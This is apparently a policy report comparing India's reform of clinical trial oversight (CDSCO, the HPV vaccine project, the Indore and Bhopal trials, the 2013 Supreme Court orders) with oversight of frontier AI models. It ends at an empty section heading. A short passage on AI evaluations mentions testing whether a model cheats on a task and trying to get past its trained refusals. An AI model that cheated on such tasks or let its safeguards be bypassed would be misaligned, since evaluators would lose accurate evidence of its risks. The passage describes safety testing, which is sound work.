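# Building frontier AI oversight capacity in India: lessons from drug trial reform

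## How drug trials and AI models are overseen

In India, anyone who wants to test a new medicine on people needs permission from the national drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), and the approval of an ethics committee for every hospital that takes part. The government rebuilt much of this system from 2013, after a series of scandals and an intervention by the Supreme Court. It now has a similar job to do in artificial intelligence. It announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, and in December 2026 it was still working out what rules, if any, should bind the companies that make the most capable AI models. In both fields, officials have to judge a product whose dangers nobody fully knows yet, and the company that wants to sell it knows the most about it.

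### From the laboratory to the patient

India's law on clinical trials is CDSCO's *The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019* (2019), usually called the 2019 Rules. They define a clinical trial as a systematic study of a new drug in human subjects to find out how it acts in the body, whether it works and what harm it does.

An Indian company that has discovered a tablet for high blood pressure, for example, first tests it on animals to learn which organs it damages, and at what dose, before choosing a dose for humans. The company gives single doses to mice and rats and watches them for 14 days, then gives repeated doses to at least two species of mammal, one of which must not be a rodent. If women of child-bearing age might take the tablet, the company also studies its effects on fertility and on unborn young. It then sends CDSCO the animal results, the chemistry, the trial plan (the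 protocol) and the participants' consent form. The fee for a first trial is 300,000 rupees (a little over $3,000), according to the guide to Indian trial rules kept by NIAID, the US government's infectious-disease institute.

In phase I, investigators give the drug to people for the first time, to learn how much a person can tolerate and how the body absorbs and clears it. The participants are healthy volunteers or certain patients, but only patients take part if the drug is toxic by nature, as many cancer drugs are. In phase II, investigators test the drug on a narrowly chosen group of patients with the disease, to see whether it works and to determine the dose. Phase III must confirm the benefit in a wider population, and its results are the main basis for permission to sell the drug. Phase IV comes after approval and covers matters that earlier trials were too small or too short to settle,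 such as the drug's interactions with other medicines.

CDSCO generally gives permission in stages, reviewing the results of one phase before it allows the next. Much of the protection for participants comes from this order, because a drug is given to more people only as evidence about it accumulates.

A foreign company submits phase I results from abroad, and CDSCO may let it repeat phase I in India or go straight to phase II. CDSCO may later let it run phase III in India alongside the same trial in other countries. Since August 2024, the regulator has also been able to waive the Indian trial for some kinds of drug, such as gene therapies and treatments for rare diseases, if authorities in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Australia or Canada have already approved them.

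### Who answers for what

The sponsor is the company or body that starts, funds and takes responsibility for the trial. It must maintain quality checks, report on progress to CDSCO and compensate participants injured by the trial.

A sponsor may delegate some or all of this work, in writing, to a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs trials for others. NIAID notes official advice that a foreign sponsor should appoint a local representative or a CRO, and that the sponsor stays responsible for the quality of the data whatever it delegates. For years CROs needed no licence of their own. *Clinical Trials* (2012), a written answer by the health minister, Ghulam Nabi Azad, to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, confirmed that no rule required them to register. A 2024 amendment now requires them to do so.

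The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at one hospital. The investigator recruits participants, explains the trial to them, gives them the drug, and treats and reports any harm. Often the investigator is also the participant's own doctor, which makes the relationship more delicate.

India has no national ethics committee. Each trial site needs approval from a registered committee, usually its own, though a hospital without one may use another committee in the same city or within 50 kilometres. Under the 2019 Rules, a committee must have at least seven members, including a lay person, a legal expert and a woman. The chair and at least half the members must come from outside the institution. The committee reviews the protocol, consent form and insurance arrangements before the trial begins, then monitors the trial and can withdraw its approval. However, the institution appoints the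 chair and members, so the committee's independence depends on people the hospital has chosen.

CDSCO oversees all of them. Its head, the Drugs Controller General of India (DCGI), grants or refuses permission, usually on the advice of a Subject Expert Committee of one pharmacologist and seven medical specialists. CDSCO's officers may enter a trial site without notice and seize records. If they find violations, the DCGI may issue a warning, reject the results, cancel the permission or bar the sponsor and the investigator from future trials. If the DCGI has not replied to an application within 90 working days, or 30 days for a drug developed in India, the sponsor may treat the permission as granted, so a delay can let a trial go ahead unexamined.

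### Consent and harm

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to join a trial after someone has explained it properly. The investigator must explain the trial aloud and provide an information sheet, both in language the person understands. The person then signs a form, or a parent signs for a child. The sheet must cover the purpose of the research, the procedures, the foreseeable risks, the other treatments available and the chance of being assigned to each treatment group. It must also make clear that participants can leave at any time without losing care to which they are otherwise entitled. If a participant cannot read, an impartial witness sits through the whole conversation and signs as well.

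A poor patient whose own doctor offers free treatment may sign a consent form because they do not feel able to refuse, even after a careful explanation. The 2019 Rules account for this by requiring ethics committees to take particular care to protect vulnerable people, including the unemployed, the impoverished and patients with incurable diseases.

An adverse event is any medical problem that occurs during treatment, whether or not it is related to the drug. It is a serious adverse event if the participant dies, nearly dies, suffers lasting disability, has to be hospitalised or kept in hospital longer, or has a child with a birth defect. For example, a participant who falls on the stairs at home and spends a week in hospital with a broken hip has had a serious adverse event.

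The investigator must report a serious adverse event to the DCGI, the sponsor and the ethics committee within 24 hours. The investigator and the sponsor then have 14 days to send in their analysis, and the ethics committee adds its opinion on compensation. After a death, the DCGI must appoint an independent expert committee to recommend a finding on the cause, and must then decide what the sponsor owes. A death counts as related to the trial not only if the drug caused it, but also if it resulted from negligence, a breach of the protocol, or failure to give the patient standard care that was available.

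A death during a trial is not necessarily caused by it. A trial of a treatment for advanced cancer will record deaths even if the drug is harmless, because many of the patients were dying when they joined. In the Lok Sabha's *Serious Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (2013), Azad said that 436 people died during Indian trials in 2012, and that 16 of those deaths were attributable to the trials. Deccan Herald's *80 die during clinical trial* reports that the health ministry gave the Supreme Court a total of 2,644 deaths from 2005 to 2012, of which 80, or about 3%, were attributable to the trials.

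The figure of 2,644 counts deaths during clinical trials, not deaths caused by them, but the figure of 80 deaths that officials attributed to the trials also deserves suspicion. In IPS's *Over 2,500 Deaths During Indian Clinical Trials* (2013), Amulya Nidhi of Swasthya Adhikar Manch, the health-rights group that had taken the government to court, objected that nobody had followed a standard protocol or carried out post-mortems, and asked how officials could have arrived at 80. The classification mattered because families received compensation only if officials blamed the trial. The objection has force because officials made these judgements before the detailed procedure for examining each death, with its independent expert committee, was introduced by an amendment in January 2013.

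The same caution applies to newer numbers. *Over 9,000 Serious Adverse Events Reported in India Clinical Trials* (Roy, 2026) reports government figures of 1,233 trial permissions and 9,821 serious adverse events from 2021 to 2025, or roughly eight events per permission. We can infer almost nothing from that ratio about how dangerous the trials were without also knowing how many people took part and how ill they were.

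### Frontier models and the people who test them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. General-purpose means that one system can write software, answer medical questions and draft a legal letter. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes a British definition that turns on whether a model can match or exceed the advanced models of the day. A model that was clearly at the frontier in 2024 may therefore be ordinary two years later under the same definition. In drug law, by contrast, a drug normally stays "new", and so under the trial rules, for four years after approval, while vaccines and some other products stay new for good.

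An AI evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. To look for dangerous abilities, testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or check whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. To study behaviour, they might give it a task that is easiest to finish by cheating and see what it does. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to provide help that its developer has trained it to refuse. If testers fail to find a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or they may have asked in the wrong way or given up too soon. The results therefore depend heavily on the testers' skill and time, and a developer in a hurry to release a model has reasons to limit both.

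Until 2023, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies mostly just briefed officials on the risks of their AI models. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to build the state's own testing skill. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon had equivalents. These institutes are usually publicly funded bodies whose staff test models, research risks and advise the government. By June 2024 the British institute had tested five models.

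AI safety institutes had different legal powers from the start. The European Union's AI Office, which does the work of a safety institute there, could enforce the bloc's AI Act, but the British institute had no regulatory powers. The American institute sat inside a standards agency, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The British institute produced its own evidence but could not refuse anything, which is nearly the reverse of how India regulates drugs. CDSCO, the drug regulator, reviews data from sponsors' trials instead of running its own, and it can refuse approval.

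### Why compare the two

India's drug trial reform is a useful comparison for AI oversight because the starting positions look alike. In both cases, the government of a fast-growing country wanted an industry in which foreign companies held much of the leading technology. Indian companies were also involved in trials, and the Lok Sabha answer shows that the national trial registry in 2012 included 79 Indian drug makers and 47 multinationals, though this counts companies, not trials. The regulator was short of staff. The Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare recorded in *The Functioning of the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO)* (2012) that permanent staff filled only 124 of 327 sanctioned posts in October 2011, with another 140 contract workers at headquarters, while the workload was growing by about 20% a year. Trials had already injured and killed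 people when the state began building the capacity to prevent such harm. With AI, India may still be able to build that capacity first. The comparison needs testing against the record, because problems that start out alike can still need different remedies. A drug trial has a named participant and a hospital that an inspector can visit, and neither has an obvious counterpart when a company releases an AI model to millions of people at once.

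## 2005 to 2012: Trials grow faster than the regulator

Before 2005, foreign drug companies had good reasons to keep their newest drugs out of India. Indian law gave no patents on medicines themselves, and Indian firms had built an industry on working out how to make other companies' molecules. A company that sent a new compound to an Indian hospital risked soon competing with a copy. India joined the World Trade Organization in 1995, and the organisation's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, required it to grant such patents, so India changed its law in 2005. *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* (Sariola, Jeffery and colleagues, 2018) explains that foreign sponsors could then test drugs there without fear of copying.

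In the same year, the government loosened the trial rules in Schedule Y, a part of the drug rules that dated from 1988 and mainly served Indian makers of generic drugs. Porter (2018), in *Regulating clinical trials in India*, describes its "phase lag", which let a sponsor run a phase II trial of a foreign drug in India only after completing phase III abroad. By then the sponsor already had most of the evidence it needed. The revised Schedule Y let Indian hospitals join phase II and phase III trials while they were running in other countries. The government also sped up approvals, opened public hospitals to trials and dropped the service taxes on trials.

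Some protections stayed or grew stronger. Foreign sponsors still generally could not run phase I trials in India, and because later-phase trials had to run alongside trials elsewhere, Indian patients would in theory face only risks that other regulators had also accepted. Ethics committee approval, previously "desirable", became compulsory. Porter thinks these measures weaken the charge that the government put business ahead of patients. The rules as written support that view, but somebody had to check that sponsors and hospitals followed them. The health ministry told the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare that in 2008, three years after the market opened, CDSCO had 111 permanent posts for all its work on drugs, including trials.

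### What the sponsors came for

Multinational companies could run trials more cheaply in India. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical research*, Mary Francis, who directs a research consultancy in Mumbai, put the saving at 40%. Salaries were low, hospital staff spoke English, and companies running trials got to know senior doctors who might later prescribe their drugs.

India also had many patients who had never been treated for their illness. In 2006 a government working group on the drug industry, advising on the next five-year plan, presented these patients as a selling point. It expected them to join trials eagerly for the good medical care and to stay until the end.

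The working group thought that India had about $100 million of a worldwide market in outsourced research worth some $60 billion, and that its share would grow at 80%. If that meant yearly growth, the Indian business would have reached almost $1.9 billion by the end of 2010. The market research firm Frost and Sullivan later estimated it at $485 million for 2010-11, about a quarter of that, but still predicted that it would pass $1 billion by 2016. Sariola and colleagues call such claims exaggerated and point out that optimistic figures helped the industry win government funding, the use of state institutions and lighter rules. The industry did grow. The DCGI's approvals peaked at 500 trials in 2010, though India's share of the world's trials remained small.

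### The HPV vaccine project

The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer. In 2009 PATH, a non-profit health organisation from Seattle, began a project to vaccinate girls aged 10 to 14 against it in Khammam district of Andhra Pradesh and Vadodara district of Gujarat. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid for the project, which cost $3.6 million and involved 24,777 girls, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Merck donated its Gardasil vaccine for Andhra Pradesh, and GSK donated its Cervarix vaccine for Gujarat. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's research body, helped plan the work, and the two states supplied health workers and cold storage. The project aimed to find out how feasible it would be to add the vaccine to the national immunisation programme, and what that would cost.

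The people in charge disagreed about whether the project was a clinical trial, which mattered because only projects classed as trials had the full protections of trial law. PATH called it an observational study because both vaccines had been on the Indian market since 2008. The DCGI said it was a clinical trial because the girls were receiving injections as part of research. The ICMR's representative on the project's advisory committee argued against the DCGI, and specifically against the deadlines for reporting serious adverse events. Experts who later advised a government inquiry sided with the DCGI, and the project's design supports them, because four of its five main outcome measures concerned safety. The DCGI did approve the project as a clinical trial in April 2009 but, in the MPs' view, took no action while PATH and its partners broke the rules.

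The fullest account of what went wrong is the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare's *Alleged Irregularities in the Conduct of Studies using Human Papilloma Virus (HPV)* (2013). The committee counted 9,543 consent forms in Andhra Pradesh, of which school hostel wardens had signed 2,763 (29%) after the state government told heads and wardens to sign in place of parents. The government inquiry found that the parents had given them no written permission. In Gujarat, 3,944 of 6,217 forms carried a thumbprint, which counts as consent only with an independent witness. An expert who examined 100 of the Andhra Pradesh forms found no witness signature on 69. Some forms had signatures dated after the vaccination.

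Parents could also have mistaken the project for a government campaign, because its publicity carried the logo of the government's National Rural Health Mission. The girls had no insurance cover. V. M. Katoch, the head of the ICMR, told the committee that staff in Gujarat had taken consent properly, but he admitted gross violations in Andhra Pradesh. The MPs, however, judged most of the forms in both states careless and incomplete. The evidence is much stronger for Andhra Pradesh, where the wardens signed and where the sample of 100 forms came from.

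Seven of the girls died, five in Andhra Pradesh and two in Gujarat. The ICMR halted the project in April 2010, after the press reported the deaths and 68 human rights and women's groups protested to the health minister. The recorded causes included suicide, drowning in a well, malaria, viral infection and, in a case without an autopsy, bleeding around the brain. The health ministry appointed three doctors to inquire. One of their expert advisers reviewed all seven cases and saw no common pattern suggesting that the vaccine was to blame, and the inquiry agreed. The parliamentary committee attacked this finding, arguing that nobody had investigated the deaths in depth, although some later accounts, including Porter's, wrongly credit the committee with it.

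The MPs also suggested that the vaccine might have prompted the suicides, because many drugs can cause suicidal thoughts. That was a reason to investigate, but it was not evidence about this vaccine. Their complaint about the records was much stronger. Families had no diary cards for noting side effects, officials reported four of the seven deaths late, and one expert thought that minor reactions had been so badly under-reported that the figures for serious ones were doubtful too. Among nearly 25,000 girls, some would have died of drowning, malaria or suicide over those months without any vaccine, and such varied causes of death make a single underlying cause less likely. The deaths were probably unrelated to the vaccine, but the project collected too little information to show this.

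One of the inquiry's three members headed a hospital department in which Merck, the maker of Gardasil, was funding another trial of the same vaccine. The ministry had not asked any of the members to declare their interests in writing. It had also assigned the inquiry an adviser, the ICMR official who had been the main link with PATH.

The committee accused PATH of disguising a trial to win the manufacturers a guaranteed public market. Under PATH's agreement with the ICMR, signed in February 2007, the project was indeed meant to help the government decide about using the vaccine, and India had not yet approved one then. But the committee inferred the commercial scheme from the choice of countries and the size of the market, and an organisation that wants to prevent cancer would also want the vaccine in the national programme. PATH (2013) replied that cervical cancer kills an estimated 72,825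 Indian women a year, and that poor girls should have the same vaccine that richer girls could buy.

Nobody faced serious consequences. The Hindu reported that the inquiry's interim findings described deficiencies in planning and execution without holding any person or agency responsible. The ethics committees responsible for monitoring the project met to review it only after the deaths were in the news. When the MPs asked in 2013 what the government had done since, they were told mainly that officials had passed on the inquiry's suggestions.

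### The Indore hospital trials

Doctors at the Maharaja Yeshwantrao Hospital, a government hospital in Indore, Madhya Pradesh, ran trials for drug companies alongside their public work. In 2011 the state police's Economic Offences Wing, which handles financial crime, investigated six of them. According to The Hindu, citing a leaked copy of the findings, the six ran 76 trials on 3,307 people between 2006 and 2010 and received 5.1 crore rupees (about $1.1 million at the time) from the companies. The police faulted them on nine counts, including failing to obtain proper consent, to insure participants for the whole trial and to pay compensation. The doctors had told neither the hospital nor the state about the money or about foreign trips that the companies paid for. The state's health minister confirmed several of the findings.

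Deccan Herald and the Free Press Journal's *MP* both reported that 32 people died during trials and 49 were seriously harmed. The Hindu had earlier reported 81 deaths, almost certainly by combining the two figures. siliconindia's *Drug Trials, Ethical Violation and Feeble Regulations in India* notes that no official body concluded that the trials had caused these deaths and injuries.

The money is also disputed. The police figure works out to roughly 15,400 rupees per participant, but that is what the doctors received, and they kept less. In *Tarnishing reputations* (2012), the Mumbai neurosurgeon Sunil Pandya defended one of the accused doctors, the neurologist Apoorva Pauranik. Pandya wrote that the DCGI and the ethics committee had approved Pauranik's trials, and that the payments critics called profit also covered the costs of the trials. The only patient to die was a 70-year-old with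 Alzheimer's disease, ten months after her last visit. Pandya had known Pauranik for decades and was plainly defending a friend, but his point about costs is sound. He also wrote that the dean had checked and signed the agreements, whereas the police found that none of the six doctors had the dean's endorsement. If Pauranik was one of the six, one of these statements is wrong, and the agreements would show which.

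Even Pandya conceded that the companies had paid the money into Pauranik's personal bank account, and he recommended a separate, audited account for each trial. A hospital that does not know what its doctors earn from a trial cannot judge whether the money affects whom they recruit. Some recruits were in a poor position to refuse. Frontline's *Criminal trials* reported that doctors in Indore had tested drugs on 233 people who had come to them for psychiatric treatment, and that a resident doctor who tried to expose the trials lost his post.

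At the end of 2011 the state fined 12 doctors 5,000 rupees each, less than $100. Governance Now's *Rs 5K fine on doctors who conducted illegal drug trials* (2012) explains that although the trials came under national drug rules, the state punished the doctors under its own nursing home law, for poor record-keeping and for not informing the district's chief medical officer. The state also said that patient confidentiality had prevented it from approaching the participants, so its investigation lacked the best source on what the doctors had told them. In 2017 the Medical Council of India, which then disciplined doctors, struck several of the accused off its register for three months. Medical Dialogues reported that the state's High Court set the order aside a year later because the council had not given the doctors a hearing. Their lawyers told the court that an investigation by the DCGI had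 cleared them in 2012.

### The Bhopal survivors

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, the capital of the same state, and left many more with lasting illness. The Bhopal Memorial Hospital and Research Centre, funded by the company's confiscated shares, opened in 2000 to treat the survivors. It then ran trials. The government told the Lok Sabha that there were eight between 2004 and August 2008, and that the hospital had received no patient complaints about them (*Bhopal Memorial Hospital and Research Centre*, 2010).

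Patients allegedly did not know that they were in trials, and so would not have complained about them. One survivor told NDTV that staff had him sign a form he did not understand whenever they gave him the medicine. NDTV counted ten trials and 279 participants, 215 of them gas survivors, whose chronic illnesses should have ruled them out. Documents described in Global Issues' *INDIA* (2011) show that the hospital's director admitted to the DCGI that trials had taken place and that about 80% of the participants were survivors. His admission does not establish that they had not consented, for which the evidence is mainly the testimony of patients and activists.

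CDSCO inspected the hospital in August 2010 and reported severe irregularities, and the DCGI issued a warning, according to *Unethical drug trials on gas victims, DGCI fumes*, a news report reposted by a Bhopal campaign group. Inspectors' reports on three of the trials later reached the newspapers. In The Independent's *From tragedy to travesty*, Nina Lakhani wrote that 14 patients had died in those three trials, including five of the seven in an antibiotic trial, and that no family had received compensation. Seven patients are too few to separate the effect of the drug from that of the infection. Critics also told The Independent that nobody had properly investigated whether any family was owed compensation, a complaint that holds whatever caused the deaths.

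### How common was it?

The cases that came to light cannot show how the average trial ran. Chandra Gulhati, an activist and the editor of a drug journal, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that consent had been perfunctory in at least 80% of trials before the courts stepped in. An official of Quintiles, a large CRO, said that several hundred trials before 2010 had complied fully with Indian and international rules. Both had an interest in the answer, and neither gave data. Inspection records should resolve this disagreement, but Porter notes that the DCGI rarely inspected a trial after approving it. In August 2012 the health minister told the Lok Sabha that rules authorising CDSCO to inspect trials, and to bar offenders from future ones, were still in draft.

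### The regulator in 2012

In May 2012 the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare published its 59th report, on CDSCO. It began with the regulator's purpose. The ministry had described CDSCO's mission as meeting the "aspirations", demands and requirements of the drug industry, while drug regulators in the United States, Britain and Australia all put public health first. The committee traced most of the system's failings to this focus on industry.

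It was also badly short of staff, with well under half of its permanent posts filled. Nine senior officers at headquarters handled about 20,000 applications a year, along with more than 200 meetings, 700 questions from Parliament and some 150 court cases. The applications alone came to around nine per officer every working day. The ministry had proposed 1,045 further posts, but filling a single vacancy took 12 to 15 months. The health secretary told the committee that doctors did not want to join. The MPs suspected that rank as well as pay put them off, because a pharmacy graduate could become DCGI, while the experience that the rules required shut out most doctors.

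To see how CDSCO approved medicines for sale, the committee asked for the files on 42 drugs, picked at random from its published list. Officials could not find three of them. All three concerned drugs that companies had withdrawn from, or never sold in, several Western markets. The other 39 files showed the following:

| What the committee found | Drugs (of 39) |
|---|---|
| No phase III trial in India, though the rules required one | 11 |
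| Indian trial with fewer than the required 100 patients | 2 |
| No opinion from medical experts before approval | 25 |
| Neither an Indian phase III trial nor an expert opinion | 4 |
| Not approved in any major developed market | 13 |

The sample was under 2% of the drugs approved since 2001, so the percentages are rough. But the ministry's own list supports the pattern. It showed 31 drugs approved between January 2008 and October 2010 without trials on Indian patients, and the committee found two more missing from the list.

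Officials replied that the rules let the DCGI waive trials in the public interest, that many of the drugs treated serious diseases, and that they took advice from specialists. A waiver can be sensible when good foreign evidence exists and patients are dying for lack of a drug. But the committee could find expert advice in only 5 of the 33 cases, and several of the drugs had been on sale abroad for years, which left plenty of time for a local trial. The committee also picked four of the 33 and asked for the safety data that companies had to submit after approval, but the ministry could not produce any.

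The complaint in the scandals was that doctors had experimented on Indians too freely, but Sariola and colleagues, who interviewed 25 health researchers and activists in 2011, found that many of them ran controlled trials themselves and regarded such trials as the best source of medical knowledge. They objected to who bore the risks of commercial trials and who gained. The MPs had a similar concern when they wrote that CDSCO should give less priority to foreign companies' trials of untested drugs than to deciding which medicines millions of Indians would take.

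When CDSCO did consult experts, their letters were often suspicious. Three professors in Delhi, Gulbarga and Kolkata sent identically worded recommendations for a drug called clevudine, and all three volunteered that the company should not have to run trials in India. Three psychiatrists in different cities wrote nearly identical letters about another drug and made the same mistake in spelling out the DCGI's title. For a third drug, four letters written on different dates in Delhi, Mumbai, Chandigarh and Secunderabad reached the office on the same day and received consecutive numbers in its register. The committee concluded that the companies had probably drafted or collected many of the letters.

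The clearest evidence concerned a trial application. In February 2007 a CDSCO official advised the company Themis Medicare, which wanted to test a combination of two existing drugs, to choose the experts itself, obtain their opinions and deliver them to the DCGI's office. Weak capacity may partly explain this. CDSCO had no database of experts and no guidelines for choosing them, and as early as 2003 an official committee had urged that the DCGI have funds to pay outside specialists promptly. These gaps would have made it tempting to let applicants do the work. The MPs thought overwork was not the whole explanation and wrote of a "collusive nexus" between drug makers, some CDSCO staff and some doctors. The letters prove that the advice was not independent, but not that anyone took a bribe. The MPs' committee asked the ministry to investigate the officials responsible and to refer the doctors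 to the Medical Council.

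## 2012 to 2013: The Supreme Court and Parliament intervene

A parliamentary committee in India can summon officials and publish its findings, but it can only recommend changes, whereas the Supreme Court can give orders. When a committee published its report on CDSCO in May 2012, the court had already held two hearings on clinical trials. By the end of 2013, the court had changed how the government approved trials.

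### How a court can supervise a ministry

Courts normally hear only people whose own rights are at stake. Indian judges relaxed this rule from the late 1970s, because the people whom officials treated worst were often too poor to sue. In a public interest litigation (PIL), any citizen or group may bring a case on behalf of people affected by a public wrong. If the wrong violates a fundamental right in the constitution, the case can start in the Supreme Court. The judges rarely hear witnesses. They read sworn written statements (affidavits) and question the lawyers, so they are better at finding out what a ministry has done than what happened to a particular patient.

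If the judges simply ordered a ministry to regulate trials properly, nobody could tell whether it had obeyed. In many public interest cases they therefore issue a series of interim orders and put off the final judgment, sometimes for years. The judges ask officials for specific facts by a set date, an official replies in an affidavit, and the petitioner's lawyer points out the gaps. Often the government's lawyer then offers a remedy, which the judges write into their next order. An official who disobeys risks prison for contempt of court. The Supreme Court of India had already used interim orders to steer medical care for Bhopal's gas victims before it gave its final directions in that case.

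### The people who built the case

Swasthya Adhikar Manch, a health-rights group from Indore, petitioned the Supreme Court in early 2012. *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016) reports that the group had documented trials in Madhya Pradesh without proper consent or compensation, and wanted an investigation of about 400 trials from 2007 to 2012. In October 2012 the judges joined its case to a petition from Anand Rai, an Indore doctor and whistleblower. Two organisations of Bhopal survivors also took part, and women's health groups filed separate petitions about the HPV vaccine project.

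Press reports made the scandals public, and doctors then used them in legal arguments. For his *Additional Affidavit on Behalf of the Petitioner*, Rai asked a range of experts to criticise the government's new rules and the proposals of its expert committee. The petitioners also cited the government's letters as evidence. According to their account of one hearing, *No Clinical trial on Global clinical trials including New Chemical Entities* (2013), the DCGI wrote in June 2011 that he had received responses about only 300 of 645 deaths, and that compensation had been paid in two cases. Without responses about more than half of the deaths, he could not have known whether most were unrelated to the trials.

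Some of their other figures were weaker. They pointed out that a ministry letter attributed 89 deaths to trials in 2010 alone, while the ministry told the court that trials had caused 80 deaths in eight years. But the 80 covered only trials of new chemical entities, drugs whose active substance is new to medicine, and the letter may have covered all trials. They also objected that only 17 of the 475 new chemical entities tested had reached the market, but most experimental drugs fail in every country, and some of these were probably still in testing.

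The fullest study of the movement is by Sariola and colleagues, whose team carried out 337 interviews, 148 of them in India, for a project on medical research in South Asia. They analysed 25 interviews with health researchers and activists, some from nine non-governmental organisations, to find out how activists influenced the trial rules. They conclude that the campaign succeeded partly because these researchers and activists spoke the same scientific language as officials and drug companies. Campaigners asked for stricter rules, though a couple of activists privately told the team they would have preferred a ban.

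The interviews date from 2011, before the court's first hearing, so they are good evidence of what activists wanted but cannot show why the judges or the ministry later acted. The 25 interviewees did not include judges, regulators or anyone from the companies that paid for trials. The researchers also belonged to the activists' networks and contributed early findings to their public meetings. This probably led interviewees to speak more frankly, but it also gave the researchers a stake in the movement's success. Their claim that campaigners played a major role is still plausible, since campaigners brought the petitions.

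### The order of 3 January 2013

The court first heard the petition on 6 February 2012 and gave the government time to reply. *Clinical Trials On Trial* (Nishith Desai Associates, 2013), a law firm's note for clients, lists two further extensions, in March and July. Later accounts differ on what the judges ordered and when, but the court's written orders (Supreme Court of India, 2013) resolve most of these differences.

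On 8 October 2012 the judges asked how many new chemical entities the DCGI had approved for trials since January 2005, how many participants had died, how many had suffered serious side effects, and what compensation they or their families had received. They gave the health secretary (the ministry's most senior civil servant) or CDSCO four weeks to answer.

Almost three months later, the judges had an affidavit from a deputy drugs controller. On 3 January 2013 they wrote that it was "hardly in compliance" and ignored it. They then recorded a promise from the government's lawyer, Sidharth Luthra, that until the court ordered otherwise, trials of new chemical entities would strictly follow the existing rules under the direct supervision of the health secretary. Those rules already bound every sponsor, so only the supervision was new. It made the health secretary, who ranked above the DCGI,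 answerable to the court.

The ministry carried out the promise by adding two layers of review. Since 2011, twelve advisory committees of medical specialists had been examining applications. On 6 February 2013 the ministry set up a Technical Committee to check their recommendations, and above it an Apex Committee of three top health officials, chaired by the health secretary. The DCGI could approve a trial only after all three levels had considered it. CDSCO's *Minutes of the Meeting Held on 27-02-2013* (2013) show that the new supervisors had little to work with. At its first meeting the Technical Committee called for a database covering sponsors, investigators, ethics committees and participants. The government's computing agency had quoted 24 lakh rupees (about $45,000 at the time) to build it.

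The DCGI paused new approvals without an order from the judges. Nishith Desai Associates reported that he had announced he would permit no new trials for at least two months from 22 January 2013, until new rules were ready. The pause did not affect trials already under way. Between November 2011 and the end of 2012, the DCGI approved 157 global trials, which run in several countries at once, or about eleven a month. In the first eight months of 2013 he approved five.

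### The 162 approvals

In July 2013 the government told the judges about its new rules on injuries, trial permissions and ethics committees, and about a bill, never enacted, that included criminal penalties. The petitioners' lawyer, Sanjay Parikh, replied that these measures left gaps in the control of new chemical entities, and Madhya Pradesh complained that nobody had consulted the states. The judges gave the health secretary four weeks to meet with the states.

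At the 13 August meeting, the health secretary concluded that restricting trials to government hospitals would not solve the problem, and that companies' payments could tempt doctors to choose participants badly. The Indore doctors' hospital had not known about the payments they received. According to the Lok Sabha, the DCGI ordered sponsors on 30 August to disclose what they paid investigators.

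By the next hearing, on 30 September, the government could also report that inspectors had visited 577 trial sites and that CDSCO had sent requests for explanation in 235 cases. The main dispute was over 162 global trials that the DCGI had approved, 157 of them before 2013, according to the order of 21 October 2013. The petitioners' account gives the impression that he approved all 162 between early July and the end of August 2013, and Kundan Pandey's news report *Centre restrained from allowing clinical drug trials* repeated this. These dates make the DCGI look reckless for approving so many trials during a court case, when he had in fact almost stopped approving them.

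Pandey and the trade magazine BioSpectrum also reported that the government had promised on 30 September not to allow the 162 trials. The government may have made that promise orally, but the written order contains neither the promise nor a ban. The judges only postponed the matter for a few weeks.

On 21 October Luthra conceded that the 157 older approvals had not gone through the two new committees, and offered to send them to both. The judges accepted and made no other order about those trials. They let the other five go ahead once the government had arranged to record participants' consent on video. A headline from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre nevertheless described the court as standing firm on a "clinical trial ban", and The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that the 162 trials had been put on hold.

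CDSCO's *Minutes of the 14th Meeting of Technical Committee* (2014) show what had happened to the 157 trials by the time the committee evaluated them. Sixty-five of the supposedly banned trials were running and 39 had finished, together about two-thirds of the total. Another 13 had not begun. Companies had withdrawn 25 before enrolling anyone and stopped 15 early. The minutes do not give the companies' reasons, though doubt about the court's intentions could easily have contributed.

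### The three tests

The October order also told the committees how to judge the 157 trials. They were to consider safety and efficacy, particularly:

1. the risk to patients against the benefit;
2. whether the drug was an innovation compared with existing treatments;
3. whether it met an unmet medical need in India.

The tests date from 21 October 2013. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta first date the court's main orders to September 2013, though they give October for the tests. *Supreme court defers hearing on clinical trials* (Koul, 2014) gives April 2014. On 21 April 2014 the judges complained that they could not tell whether the committees had applied the tests, and told the government to add a column for each test to its application form.

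A drug that damages the liver might pass the first test if it treats an otherwise fatal cancer, but not if it treats headaches. The second test counts against a drug that does the same job as ten others already on sale. The third concerns fairness more than safety. Sariola and colleagues cite a study of 224 trials with Indian sites, 91 of which led to approval in India, the United States or the European Union. In 36 of those cases, regulators had approved the drug in the West but not in India, so Indian patients had taken the risk of testing medicines that their own doctors could not prescribe. None of the three tests deals with price, so a drug that meets an Indian need can still be too expensive for most Indians.

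The judges did not define "innovation" or "unmet need", or explain what a committee should do with a drug that passed one test and failed another. A cheap copy of an expensive biological medicine, for example, is hardly innovative but may meet a serious need.

The Technical Committee's first decisions after the April 2014 order suggest that the tests changed what it recorded more than what it decided. It approved all five applications for global trials or new chemical entities. For each one it recorded, in almost identical words, that animal studies and earlier human trials justified the new trial. The unmet need it recorded for a tablet to treat high blood pressure in the lungs was the convenience of a weekly dose. Five cases are too few to prove that the tests had no effect, and companies may have stopped submitting weaker proposals. But the committee could have given the same kinds of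 reasons for approving most drugs.

### Parliament's report on the HPV project

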